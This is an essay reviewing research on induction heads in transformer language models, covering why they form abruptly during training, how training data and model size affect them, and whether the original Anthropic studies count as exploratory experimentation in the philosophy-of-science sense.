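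Even copying doesn't need many induction heads if a model has another way to do it. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with 1.7 billion parameters and a dedicated copying component. When tested on repeated sequences of 128 random tokens, these models had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and they copied better.

### How large were the models?

The largest model in which anyone in these studies ablated induction heads while sparing function vector heads was Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters. Bajaj and colleagues studied models with up to 9 billion and acknowledge that these are not among the largest available. Bansal and colleagues studied a 66-billion-parameter model but did not control for the overlap with function vector heads. In 2020, GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters, 25 times as many as that Llama 2 model. The gap is probably wider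 today, though companies often don't publish the sizes of their leading models.

The trends in Yin and Steinhardt's data suggest that induction heads would matter even less for few-shot learning in larger models. The gap between the two kinds of head widened as models grew from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Induction heads' lead on the token-loss difference also shrank, so it might disappear at some larger size. But extending these trends to models at least 25 times larger is the kind of extrapolation that made the 2022 claim uncertain.

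These models also differ from current ones in more than size. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on prompts where copying gives the wrong answer. A prompt might say that the ending "or" means "big" and "nak" means "many", give "zud-or-um" as the form for "big one zud", and ask for "big many wug". The rule gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um". Six models strongly preferred the copied answer and eight the right one. Pythia copied even with 12 billion parameters, while a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion applied the rule. In several models, switching off the heads that most favoured copying made the copied answer less likely, but the models still preferred it.

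More than half of the models in Yin and Steinhardt's sample are Pythia models, and the rest are GPT-2 and Llama 2 models, so the results may not hold even for newer models of the same size. Many current models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Saanum and colleagues point out that their models predicted the next token without such reasoning, which might change where induction heads attend.

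## Why do induction heads appear so abruptly?

Induction heads form suddenly, although we might expect new abilities to develop gradually because each training step changes a model's weights only slightly. Olsson and colleagues showed when the heads form, but they couldn't explain why the change is so sudden.

Some of the suddenness may come from how researchers measure it. In *200 COP in MI Analysing Training Dynamics*, a list of open problems, Neel Nanda warns that accuracy changes more sharply than loss, and that a logarithmic time axis makes any change look sharper. A model's probability for the right token can rise for a long time before that token becomes the most likely one and accuracy improves. In one model that Aoyama and colleagues trained, accuracy at continuing repeated random tokens began to rise slightly later than the heads' prefix matching scores. But the phase change also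 appears as a bump in the loss, so the use of accuracy can't fully explain it.

### A task that requires induction

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied the question in a network small enough to train on a laptop in about seven minutes. It had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLP layers. Each training sequence consisted of a handwritten character, its label, a different character, its label, and then one of the two characters again. The network had to give the last character's label. For the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", the answer is 0.

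The researchers used 50 characters and five labels, and assigned the labels at random in every sequence, so memorising which label goes with which character didn't help. The network had to find the earlier copy of the last character and repeat the label that followed it, as an induction head does.

The loss first fell to 0.69 nats and stayed there for a while. During this plateau, the network gave each of the two labels in the sequence a probability of about one half, so it had learned to limit its guesses to those two but not to pick the right one. Then the loss dropped suddenly to almost zero and accuracy reached 99.99%. During the drop, second-layer heads began to attend to the right label. The trained network also handled new characters and new pairs of labels.

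### Why parts that are useless alone improve together

The researchers begin their explanation with the fact that an induction head needs several parts to work at once. To predict the right label, the head must attend to it more than to the other label and also copy it. Neither ability helps without the other, so the parts' contributions are closer to multiplicative than additive.

To show what follows from this, Singh and colleagues extended a toy model by Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris, in which training has to find vectors whose product matches a target. The idea also works with three numbers that should multiply to 1:

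loss = ½ (1 − a · b · c)²

Gradient descent, the usual training method, increases a at a rate of (1 − a·b·c) · b · c. How fast a improves therefore depends on how good b and c already are. If all three numbers start at 0.1, training goes as follows:

1. The product is 0.001. Doubling a would raise it only to 0.002, which hardly affects the loss, so a grows very slowly, at a rate of about 0.01. The same is true of b and c.
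2. When all three have reached 0.2, each grows about four times as fast as at the start. The product is still only 0.008, so the loss has barely changed.
3. At 0.5, each grows about 22 times as fast as at the start. The product is 0.125, and the loss now falls quickly.
4. As the product approaches 1, little error remains and growth slows down.

The next table compares this with cases where some of the numbers start at the right value. One unit of time is 100 training steps with a step size of 0.01.

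| Numbers still to learn | Product at the start | Time until the product is 0.1 | Time until it is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 0.001 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| a and b | 0.01 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Only a | 0.1 | 0 | 2.2 |

The rise from 0.1 to 0.9 takes about two units of time in every case, but the wait before it differs. With three numbers to learn, almost nothing visible happens for the first 80% of the time, and most of the improvement comes in the last 20%. With one number, there is no wait, and learning is fastest at the start.

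If all three numbers were exactly zero, training would not change them. Singh and colleagues prove that this is a saddle point, where the loss is locally flat but falls further away in some directions. A small step of size ε in the right direction lowers the loss roughly in proportion to ε² with two parts and ε³ with three, so each additional part makes the plateau harder to leave.

### Clamping parts of the circuit

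The toy model shows how a sudden drop could arise, but not that an induction head has such parts. To look for them, the researchers used a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they held some of the network's activations (its intermediate results) at the values a perfect component would produce and let the rest of the network learn. Optogenetics, in which neuroscientists control the activity of chosen neurons, inspired the method.

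Unlike ablation, clamping shows how the remaining parts would develop if one part had worked from the start. Inserting trained weights would not have been a fair test, because networks with different starting weights represent the same information in different dimensions of the residual stream.

For these experiments, the researchers left only one second-layer head active, the one that had become the strongest induction head in the full network.

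| What they clamped | What the network still had to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| The attention pattern of one previous-token head | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | Previous-token step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
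| Previous-token step and copying | Matching | Closer to a smooth exponential curve |
| Previous-token step and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential curve |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the phase change comes mainly from the interaction of three subcircuits. One passes each token's identity to the next position, one matches the current token with those identities, and one copies the label to the output. Earlier researchers had concentrated on the first two and often assumed that copying was easy. The evidence is weakest for the first subcircuit, because none of the clamps left it as the only one to be learned.

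Measuring snapshots from an ordinary training run would not have revealed this. In the toy model, the researchers trained all three vectors normally, then set two of them to the right values in each snapshot and measured the loss. The third vector still seemed to improve suddenly, because its growth had depended on the other two throughout training.

The three subcircuits also explain why some data delay the phase change. More characters and more labels both made it come later. Adding characters made matching slower to learn but not copying, while adding labels made copying slower to learn but not matching. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, but they didn't test this.

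### Redundant heads

In the full network, all eight second-layer heads behaved like induction heads to some extent. Removing any one of them made almost no difference, except that removing the strongest lowered accuracy to about 98%. When the researchers removed the other seven, the strongest head alone also reached about 98%. So a head that could solve nearly the whole task looked almost dispensable when only that head was removed. This is the masking that Olsson and colleagues had worried about when they ablated heads one at a time.

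The researchers retrained the network with only one of its eight second-layer heads active, testing each head in turn, and it learned the task every time. But the phase change came later than in the full network, so the extra heads seem to speed up learning.

The later heads may form to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones, but the evidence for this is mixed. On its own, the strongest head got 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences wrong, and the other heads generally did worse on these than on the rest. But when the researchers gave every head a perfect attention pattern, two of the others made almost no errors in copying the labels on which the strongest head made most of its mistakes.

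The first layer was also redundant, with three previous-token heads. Each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads, and some induction heads could use more than one previous-token head. Other first-layer heads helped with copying by supplying information to the second layer's values. Elhage and colleagues had found little of this V-composition in their two-layer language model, so the toy network didn't learn quite the same circuit.

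### Two stages in a language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed a small language model of about 3 million parameters as it trained on ordinary text. Like the model in which Elhage and colleagues found induction heads, it had two attention layers and no MLP layers.

They divided its training into stages without using any measure of induction. Instead they estimated the local learning coefficient, which describes how freely a model's weights can change without raising its loss. In the simplest case, if V(ε) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε

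V(ε) ≈ constant · ε^λ

where λ is the coefficient. Halving ε halves the volume if λ is 1 and quarters it if λ is 2. A lower coefficient means that more changes to the weights leave the loss unaffected, so the model is simpler in this sense. The researchers took plateaus in the coefficient as the boundaries between stages, then looked for changes in the model during each one.

| Training steps | What changed |
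|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which tokens tend to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and the token-loss difference rose |

The apparently single phase change therefore consisted of at least two. The loss changed only slightly while the previous-token heads were forming, and fell more when the induction heads formed. The two changes overlapped somewhat, because the previous-token heads kept getting stronger during the last of these stages. The coefficient also fell in the stage before that, and Hoogland and colleagues don't know why the model became simpler then.

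The heads that later formed the circuit had begun reading from and writing to shared dimensions by the second stage. This resembles the long wait in the toy model, when the parts grow but their product stays small. But there may be an important difference. In Singh and colleagues' task, only the final label counted, so a previous-token head was presumably little use until the rest of the circuit existed. In ordinary text, such a head could already help predict common three-token sequences, which might explain how a language model develops previous-token heads before induction heads.

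Hoogland and colleagues saw similar stages when they repeated the training from other starting points, but they don't claim that all transformers develop this way. The circuit has more parts than the simplest account describes. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), a later study of the same model, identifies two previous-token heads, two induction heads and a head that attends to the current token.

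### Several phases, several circuits

A model can also go through several abrupt changes because it replaces one strategy with another. *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) describes an artificial task that copying can't solve. Each sequence contained four items with their labels, followed by a new item. Each item had three possible labels, one from each of three sets, and the network had to work out from the examples which set applied. This is a little like seeing "France → Paris, Spain → Madrid" and having to complete "Japan →".

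The network, which had two attention layers with one head each and an MLP, improved in three jumps:

| Phase | Accuracy | What the network used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | Only the new item, so it had to guess among three labels |
| 2 | About 75% | The new item and the labels in the examples, but not which item each label belonged to |
| 3 | 100% | Complete pairs of items and labels |

Labels can help the network even if it doesn't know which items they belong to. Suppose there are only two sets, no two items share a label within a set, and no item has the same label in both. If "cat" is either "red" or "blue" and the examples give some other item the label "red", then "cat" must be "blue", whichever item that was.

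In the third phase, first-layer attention combined each item with its label, much as a previous-token head does. The resulting circuit therefore shared part of the induction circuit's design but had a different function. When Minegishi and colleagues changed the settings so that copying did solve the task, they got an ordinary induction circuit and only one jump.

With several heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly, but measures of the individual circuits still changed abruptly. A smooth learning curve can therefore hide sudden changes. Nanda predicts that most circuits in language models form suddenly but contribute too little to be noticeable in the average loss. On this view, induction heads are unusual because they affect so many predictions.

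Another artificial task shows a similar order of development. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* describes transformers trained on random sequences in which each symbol affects the next, with new rules for every sequence. The models first gave every symbol the same probability. They then based their predictions on how often each symbol had appeared in the sequence, and later switched rapidly to basing them on which symbols had followed the current one earlier in the sequence.

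### What the training data must contain

The data also affects whether induction heads form and how abruptly. Gautam Reddy studied this in 2023 with an artificial task in which a network could either copy a label from the sequence or memorise it. Repeating the relevant items within a sequence favoured induction over memorising. He attributed the sudden change to a chain of nested operations that the network learns one after another. Singh and colleagues give a similar explanation, but point out that his measurements tracked ordinary training and were therefore correlational.

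Aoyama and colleagues separated two aspects of repetition in language-like data. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the sequence (not counting immediate repeats). Reliability is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as the first time. They trained 60 small models on artificial text based on the word-pair statistics of web pages, using a different combination of frequency and reliability for each model.

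Reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. With a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 90%, induction heads formed. With the values swapped, they did not, even though 9% of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases. The boundary in their fitted model is

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

The reliability has to be about 37% if 10% of tokens are repeats, and about 89% if only 1% are. This fits Tom Lieberum's observation that a context of four tokens can be enough in artificial data, where an experimenter can make the earlier continuation right every time.

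Repetition alone wasn't quite enough. In fully artificial data where the current token had no influence on the next, heads did not learn the induction attention pattern even with both values at 90%, though some other measures showed partly induction-like behaviour.

Aoyama and colleagues also varied the amount of repetition in ordinary text by choosing which passages to train on. More repetition made the prefix matching scores rise more steeply, but had no significant effect on when they began to rise. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. So the abruptness of the phase change depends partly on the text, while its timing depends mainly on batch size and context length.

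An earlier phase change did not always lead to a lower final loss. Larger batches made induction heads form after fewer steps, but with the total amount of text held constant, the final loss fell only up to a batch size of 64 passages and then rose.

### Direct effect or common cause?

The toy experiments can't show whether induction heads cause most of the improvement during a language model's phase change. Singh and colleagues chose a task that a network can hardly solve without induction, so induction heads were almost certain to improve performance directly. Their results do show that one circuit can produce a sudden improvement without any general change in how the network works.

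In Hoogland and colleagues' small language model, heads in the two layers began to compose thousands of steps before in-context learning improved. This is some evidence against one possible common cause, the moment when layers begin to work together. In the training experiment by Şahin and colleagues, the sudden rise in the token-loss difference disappeared once they left out the tokens that induction could predict, which points towards a direct effect of induction on that measure.

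*What Survives the Reset* describes a more direct test in language models with 127 million parameters, 12 layers and MLPs. The researchers trained a "donor" model on 100 million words of English, then replaced its token vectors, output step and tokenizer with new ones. After a further 30 million words, its loss was about 0.22 nats lower than that of a model that had started from random weights. To find the source of this advantage, they copied parts of the donor into an otherwise random model before training:

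| Parts copied from the donor | Share of the donor's advantage |
|---|---|
| First layer | 14% |
| Two previous-token heads and four induction heads | 15% |
| First layer and these six heads | 79% |
| First layer and six random heads from the same layers | 37% |

The combined effect of the parts was far larger than the sum of their separate effects, as in the toy model. The first layer's MLP adds the same signal at every position, and the previous-token heads need this signal to attend by position alone. In the reverse experiment, the researchers gave the donor's first layer and six heads new random weights, and only 6% of the advantage remained.

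They also built the circuit by hand, using measurements from the donor but none of its weights, and this gave a random model the donor's full advantage. So the circuit itself must have lowered the loss, rather than some knowledge of English in the copied weights. The advantage shrank as ordinary models formed their own induction heads, and was only about 1% in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) after 300 million words.

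This is strong evidence that the circuit directly improves early predictions in a language model. However, the researchers measured only the average loss, not in-context learning. Their results also don't fully rule out a common cause. The first layer and the two previous-token heads alone gave 64% of the advantage, compared with 39% for the first layer and the four induction heads. The previous-token heads may have helped the model form new induction heads quickly, or they may also have supported other circuits.

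## Was the induction-head research exploratory in this sense?

By the time researchers were clamping parts of the circuit to explain the phase change, they knew what they had to explain. The team at Anthropic that first described induction heads had to find that out, and much of its work was exploratory in Steinle's sense. The team noticed the heads, and a bump in the loss curve of a two-layer model. It surveyed many models and snapshots to see what changed together. In the smeared-key experiment, it derived a prediction from a hypothesis and checked it. These stages may have overlapped in time, but they do differently on the five tests:

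| Test | Noticing the heads and the bump | Surveying models and snapshots | Smeared-key experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theory of the phenomenon directs the work | Probably met | Mostly met | Not met |
| Systematic variation | Partly met | Met, with gaps | Hardly met |
| If-then regularities | Met | Met | Met |
| New or revised concepts | Met | Met | Not met |
| Reduction to necessary conditions | Met | Hardly met | Met |

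Nobody seems to have applied Steinle's notion to induction heads, or to interpretability in general, so these verdicts rest on the two Anthropic papers and on what Neel Nanda said on the podcast AXRP. Recent philosophical work on the field addresses other questions. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) that philosophers can help researchers clarify their concepts and refine their methods. Stein argues in *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?* (2026) that central examples of the research do not explain networks mechanistically, because such complex systems are hard to break down into parts with identifiable functions. *Machine Learning and Theory Ladenness* (2024) cites Steinle, but it is about machine learning, not interpretability.

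The test about theory is the hardest to apply, and critics of the label would focus on it, so the other four are easier to start with.

### Variation

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues mainly varied the number of layers. The 2022 survey varied much more, to find out what the phase change depends on. The researchers compared one-layer models with deeper ones and learned that the change depends on depth. They also compared models with and without MLP layers and learned that it does not depend on MLPs. Feest and Devezer describe exploration as a "carefully planned, systematic mapping of unknown spaces", and the series of small models comes close to that.

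The ablations also look like a survey. The researchers removed every head, one at a time, in many snapshots, although they could have tested whether induction heads cause in-context learning by removing only those heads and a few others for comparison. They came across a head that mattered for the phase change without being an induction head, and learned that removing most other heads increases the token-loss difference. The design was weaker as a test because they never removed all the induction heads together.

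The researchers never varied the random starting weights or the order of the training text, and a critic could object that this makes the work less exploratory. Keeping the same starting weights does make the results less reliable. But repeating a run from new weights mainly shows how uncertain a result is, and variation for that purpose doesn't make an experiment exploratory, so leaving it out doesn't make one less exploratory. Retraining from new weights was also a familiar method, since Olsson and colleagues cite earlier work that compared neurons in retrained versions of the same model.

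The order of the text is a more serious omission, because it could help determine when the phase change happens. Batch size and context length could too. The researchers also kept these the same, and Aoyama and colleagues later found that they matter a great deal. The survey was therefore incomplete even as exploration. But Feest and Devezer think of exploration as something that many projects do together, and Aoyama and colleagues continued the survey by varying conditions it had held constant.

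### Regularities and concepts

The survey's main results are if-then regularities, with one-layer models as the contrasting case. They describe what happens in the phase change and under which conditions, and they would be worth knowing even if the researchers' explanation were wrong. If Stein's argument extends to induction heads, for example, the research explained less than the researchers hoped, but induction heads and in-context learning would still develop in the same window of training.

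Olsson and colleagues also reported regularities they could not explain, under the heading "Unexplained Curiosities". One was a constant token-loss difference of 0.4 nats, which doesn't follow from their hypothesis. If they had only wanted to test the hypothesis, they might have mentioned the difference as a complication, but they would hardly have gone on to compare the full-scale models at many other positions in the text to see whether the value was an artefact.

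The research also produced a new concept, the induction head. Researchers already classified attention heads by where they attend, and the previous-token head was a familiar example. An induction head attends to whatever followed an earlier copy of the current token, a relation that nobody had named. The definition was loose at first, and within three months the researchers had replaced it with a narrower one based on behaviour. They also introduced the term "phase change" for a stretch of training, which they tentatively compared to melting ice.

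This conceptual change was smaller than Ampère's. Ampère needed a new concept even to state his rule. Olsson and colleagues could describe most of what they saw with existing terms, and for "in-context learning" they only had to choose between two meanings already in use. Still, they revised their main concept as they worked.

### Necessary conditions

Elhage and colleagues reduced induction to two attention layers, no MLPs, and a text of repeated random tokens. The survey did little of this simplifying, since it was meant to cover larger and more complicated models. The smeared-key experiment simplified the most, because it removed the second layer and the phase change still happened. So a model needs some way to find a token by what came before it, but that doesn't have to involve a second layer.

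Oddly, the experiment that best meets this test is also the one most clearly guided by a hypothesis. This may be because an experimenter needs some idea of what is essential to an effect before removing everything else. Ampère's astatic needle likewise depended on his knowing that the Earth's magnetism was interfering with the result. Researchers may often try to simplify an effect late in an exploration, when they have already begun to form a theory.

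### Did the mathematics direct the work?

The researchers did have a theory of a sort. Elhage and colleagues had worked out a mathematical description of transformers, and Olsson and colleagues write that their general approach draws heavily on it. They took from it some of their measurements and the terms they use to describe induction heads, such as K-composition and the QK and OV circuits.

One of these measurements shows how much theory an instrument can contain. The matching matrix of the 2021 analysis describes the connection between an induction head and a single previous-token head. Larger models have many earlier heads, some of which attend to the previous token only part of the time. Olsson and colleagues therefore computed such a matrix for every earlier head and combined them:

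score = trace of Σₖ pₖ Mₖ

Here Mₖ is the matching matrix through earlier head k, pₖ is the average share of head k's attention that goes to the previous token, and the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. If one earlier head gives 90% of its attention to the previous token and another gives 5%, the first head's matrix counts 18 times as much. A large positive score means the later head attends to positions where the preceding token matches the current one.

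This score assumes the two-head circuit. A head that performed induction by pointer arithmetic could get a low score, because it doesn't rely on a previous-token head. But the researchers defined induction heads by behavioural scores, which assume much less, and used the trace as a further check. If the survey had depended on the trace, they could have found only heads that fit their theory of the mechanism.

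The researchers used the mathematics as a tool in the ablations. They could remove a head's output while keeping every attention pattern fixed only because the output and the patterns come from separate circuits. They call this a "surprising application" of the earlier insight. The geneticists Kenneth Waters describes likewise used their theory of inheritance without trying to test it.

More importantly, the mathematics was a theory of the architecture, describing what a transformer with given weights will compute, and not a theory of the phase change. One could work out from it that a one-layer model would struggle to perform induction, and so expect the heads to be missing there. Nobody could have derived from it that the heads would form suddenly, that their formation would leave a visible bump in the loss, or that models of very different sizes would end up with the same token-loss difference.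 Olsson and colleagues write that they would naively have expected in-context learning to improve gradually and to be greater in larger models.

The survey also began at the point where the researchers could no longer work out the circuits mathematically from the weights, because the models had many layers and MLPs. Instead, they observed models, disturbed them and followed their training. They compare this to neuroscience, where researchers watch brains develop, study patients with injuries, interfere with brain function in animals and look closely at a few neurons. Each of these methods has a rough counterpart in the paper: the snapshots, the ablations, the smeared keys, and the three heads they examined in the largest model. Neuroscientists use such methods partly because they have no complete theory of the brain to start from.

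Not all of their comparisons suggest exploration. They also liken scaling laws to thermodynamics and the study of circuits to the study of individual particles. In physics, statistical mechanics connects these two levels, and they hoped the phase change would help connect the corresponding levels in neural networks. Here they were looking for a theory, although they did not yet have one.

Researchers need the methods of neuroscience to study neural networks, even though they know a network's weights exactly and can calculate its output for any input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that this is peculiar to the field. Researchers usually don't know how a network solves a task, because training produced the solution and nobody designed it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to a physicist who knows all the fundamental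 particles and forces and can manipulate each atom at will. They conclude that interpretability is a natural science whose objects are artificial and abstract.

If they are right, researchers can know the architecture completely and still have no theory of the phenomenon, and the test is about theory of the phenomenon. But they don't describe the science as mainly exploratory. They describe researchers as naturalists studying a complex system, which fits the survey, and also as people who make conjectures and refute them, which fits the smeared-key experiment better. They define mechanistic interpretability as producing explanations that are, among other things, falsifiable. By that definition, a survey that finds regularities without explaining them would be only preparation for mechanistic interpretability.

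They also write that experiments in this field are perfectly reproducible. Measurements on a saved snapshot of a model are, since the same input always gives the same numbers, but training isn't reproducible in the same way, because a run from new starting weights produces a different model. The 34 models in the study were nearly all of different kinds, so researchers would need to see more of each kind before deciding which features were typical.

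### A paper built around a hypothesis

The other main objection to calling the research exploratory is that the 2022 paper is organized around a hypothesis. Olsson and colleagues state it in the abstract, then present six arguments for it and grade how strongly each one supports it. They introduce the models trained only on books as a way to strengthen the hypothesis. If the paper is read as an account of how the research went, it describes a test of that hypothesis.

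The paper's contribution statement gives reasons to think the research was exploratory. According to the statement, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested the "arguments" structure, and he and three colleagues refined the individual arguments in conversation. Catherine Olsson is credited with most of the research, including "many iterations of experiments" that the paper leaves out. The statement also says that Chris Olah saw the bump before he connected it with in-context learning, so the observation came before the hypothesis.

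Nanda told AXRP that such projects usually follow a similar course. Researchers start by exploring, and collect evidence that is "often murky and confusing". They keep asking how an attractive hypothesis could be wrong. Once they are fairly sure of it, they turn to "confirmatory work" and try to establish it properly. He said this makes the research hard to divide into separate lines of evidence. He also thought the sixth argument, which extends the results from small models to large ones, was correct but did not deserve to be listed separately.

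He described much of the field as "just trying to figure out the basic rules of networks", and said that being too goal-directed in basic science can be a mistake. If he is right about the pattern, the hypothesis organised the paper and the later experiments, but not the early experiments.

The smeared-key experiment belongs to the later part. If the one-layer model had failed to improve, that would have counted against the hypothesis. Nanda found this evidence especially valuable because it did not depend on deciding which heads to call induction heads. The prediction came from knowing how the mechanism works, so an exploratory experiment, which would have had no mechanism to draw a prediction from, could not have provided this kind of support.

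It is harder to tell whether the survey was exploratory. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, remarked that he rarely sees a paper in which three lines of evidence support a claim and a fourth rules it out. The missing experiments might have been further variations of the conditions, as one would expect in an exploration. They might equally have been tests that failed, possibly because of mistakes in the code. Nanda mentioned that major bugs had invalidated results several times and forced the team to repeat its work. Nobody outside the team can tell how many of the missing experiments were of each kind.

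The order of events also affects how strongly the survey supports the hypothesis. Psychologists worry about HARKing ("hypothesizing after the results are known"), in which a researcher forms a hypothesis to fit a pattern and then presents the same data as confirmation. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers connected the bump to in-context learning after seeing one two-layer model or after seeing the curves of a dozen models. If they had seen only one, every model they examined afterwards was a new test that the hypothesis could have failed. If they had already seen a dozen, those models helped to suggest the hypothesis and so give it less independent support.

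For Ampère, historians can answer such questions from the manuscripts he wrote at the time. The nearest equivalent here would be Anthropic's training logs and working notes, but Anthropic published neither with the paper. Later recollections are a poor substitute. Nanda warned on the AXRP podcast that he was mostly guessing about how research tends to go. Less than a year after the paper, he also remembered the smeared-key models as having no bump or phase change, contrary to what the paper reports.

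So exploration plausibly came first, but the evidence is not conclusive. It consists of a few sentences about who did what, a general description by one of the researchers, and the kind of results the team reported. The results are perhaps the best evidence, because the surprises and unexplained findings would be hard to account for if the team had used a theory to choose its experiments from the start.

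### Exploration in computing

Philosophers first described exploratory experimentation in physics and biology, and computing differs from both because researchers make the things they study. *Stretching the Traditional Notion of Experiment in Computing* (Schiaffonati, 2015) recounts a long argument about what this means for experiments. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, wrote that every new machine is an experiment and that people learn from it by watching it run. Four years later, the computer scientist Peter Denning replied that building a system to "see what happens" was not enough. He wanted a clear plan for testing a clear hypothesis, and he told his colleagues not to call "hacking" science.

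The smeared-key experiment was good science by Denning's standard, but Olah's discovery of the bump would not have counted until somebody turned it into a hypothesis.

Schiaffonati thinks that this standard leaves out part of what computer scientists do. Matti Tedre had already distinguished five things that they call experiments: showing that a system can work at all, evaluating it under set conditions, trying it out in the real world, comparing several solutions to a problem, and running a controlled experiment in the traditional sense. The survey of 34 models doesn't fit easily under any of these. The researchers weren't trying to show that their models worked or to find the best one. They controlled many conditions, but for much of the survey they had no definite prediction to test.

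Schiaffonati proposes the idea of "explorative experiments" to make room for other practices. Philosophical work on exploratory experimentation partly inspired the idea. In an explorative experiment, people investigate what an artefact can do and how it interacts with its surroundings, without a proper theory of it. They can't state clear hypotheses or anticipate all the plausible outcomes, so they can't fully control the experiment in advance. They have to apply some of the control after the artefact is already in use in society.

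The induction-head research matches one half of this description. The researchers had no theory of what training would produce, and the phase change surprised them. But they had almost complete control over the small models, including the number of layers and when to save snapshots. They had less control over the full-scale models, but they still did not have to release a model to the public to study its attention heads. Schiaffonati's definition combines not knowing what will happen with not being able to control the conditions, but one can occur without the other. Ampère, for example, could not foresee which way a needle would turn, but he had full control over where he put the wire.

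Elliott's scheme describes the survey better. The researchers were looking for regularities, used theory as background, and collected masses of data. They scored every head in every snapshot of 12 small models and the six full-scale ones, producing roughly 150,000 values for prefix matching alone. Biologists who measure the activity of thousands of genes at once work in a similar way. Elliott also counts making measurements reliable as exploratory work. Nanotoxicologists, for instance, must learn to produce particles with precise characteristics before they can find out which characteristics are harmful. Olsson and colleagues likewise had to construct their scores for copying and prefix matching, and they checked them against the weights of small models before relying on them in large ones.

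### Publishing before the evidence is conclusive

Olsson and colleagues took nearly the opposite position to Denning's on what is worth reporting. They expected indirect evidence to become common as interpretability advanced, and wanted to establish a norm of publishing it even when it was inconclusive. Like a signature-based search at a collider, such a norm accepts some false alarms to avoid missing a discovery, since other groups can follow up a possible connection only if they hear about it.

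The norm suits the regularities better than it suits the hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning. If a regularity turns out to need a further condition, such as enough repetition in the training text, other researchers can add that condition and keep the rest. The hypothesis, however, is easy to repeat without its qualifications, and several later papers did so.

Feest and Devezer reject selective reporting even in exploratory work. They draw on the statistician John Tukey, who thought that exploration should describe what recurs in the data as well as what is striking, and they think negative results can be important too. Olsson and colleagues partly met this standard by listing the heads and models that did not behave as expected. But they did not describe the experiments they left out, so readers can't tell how many of those also had unexpected results.
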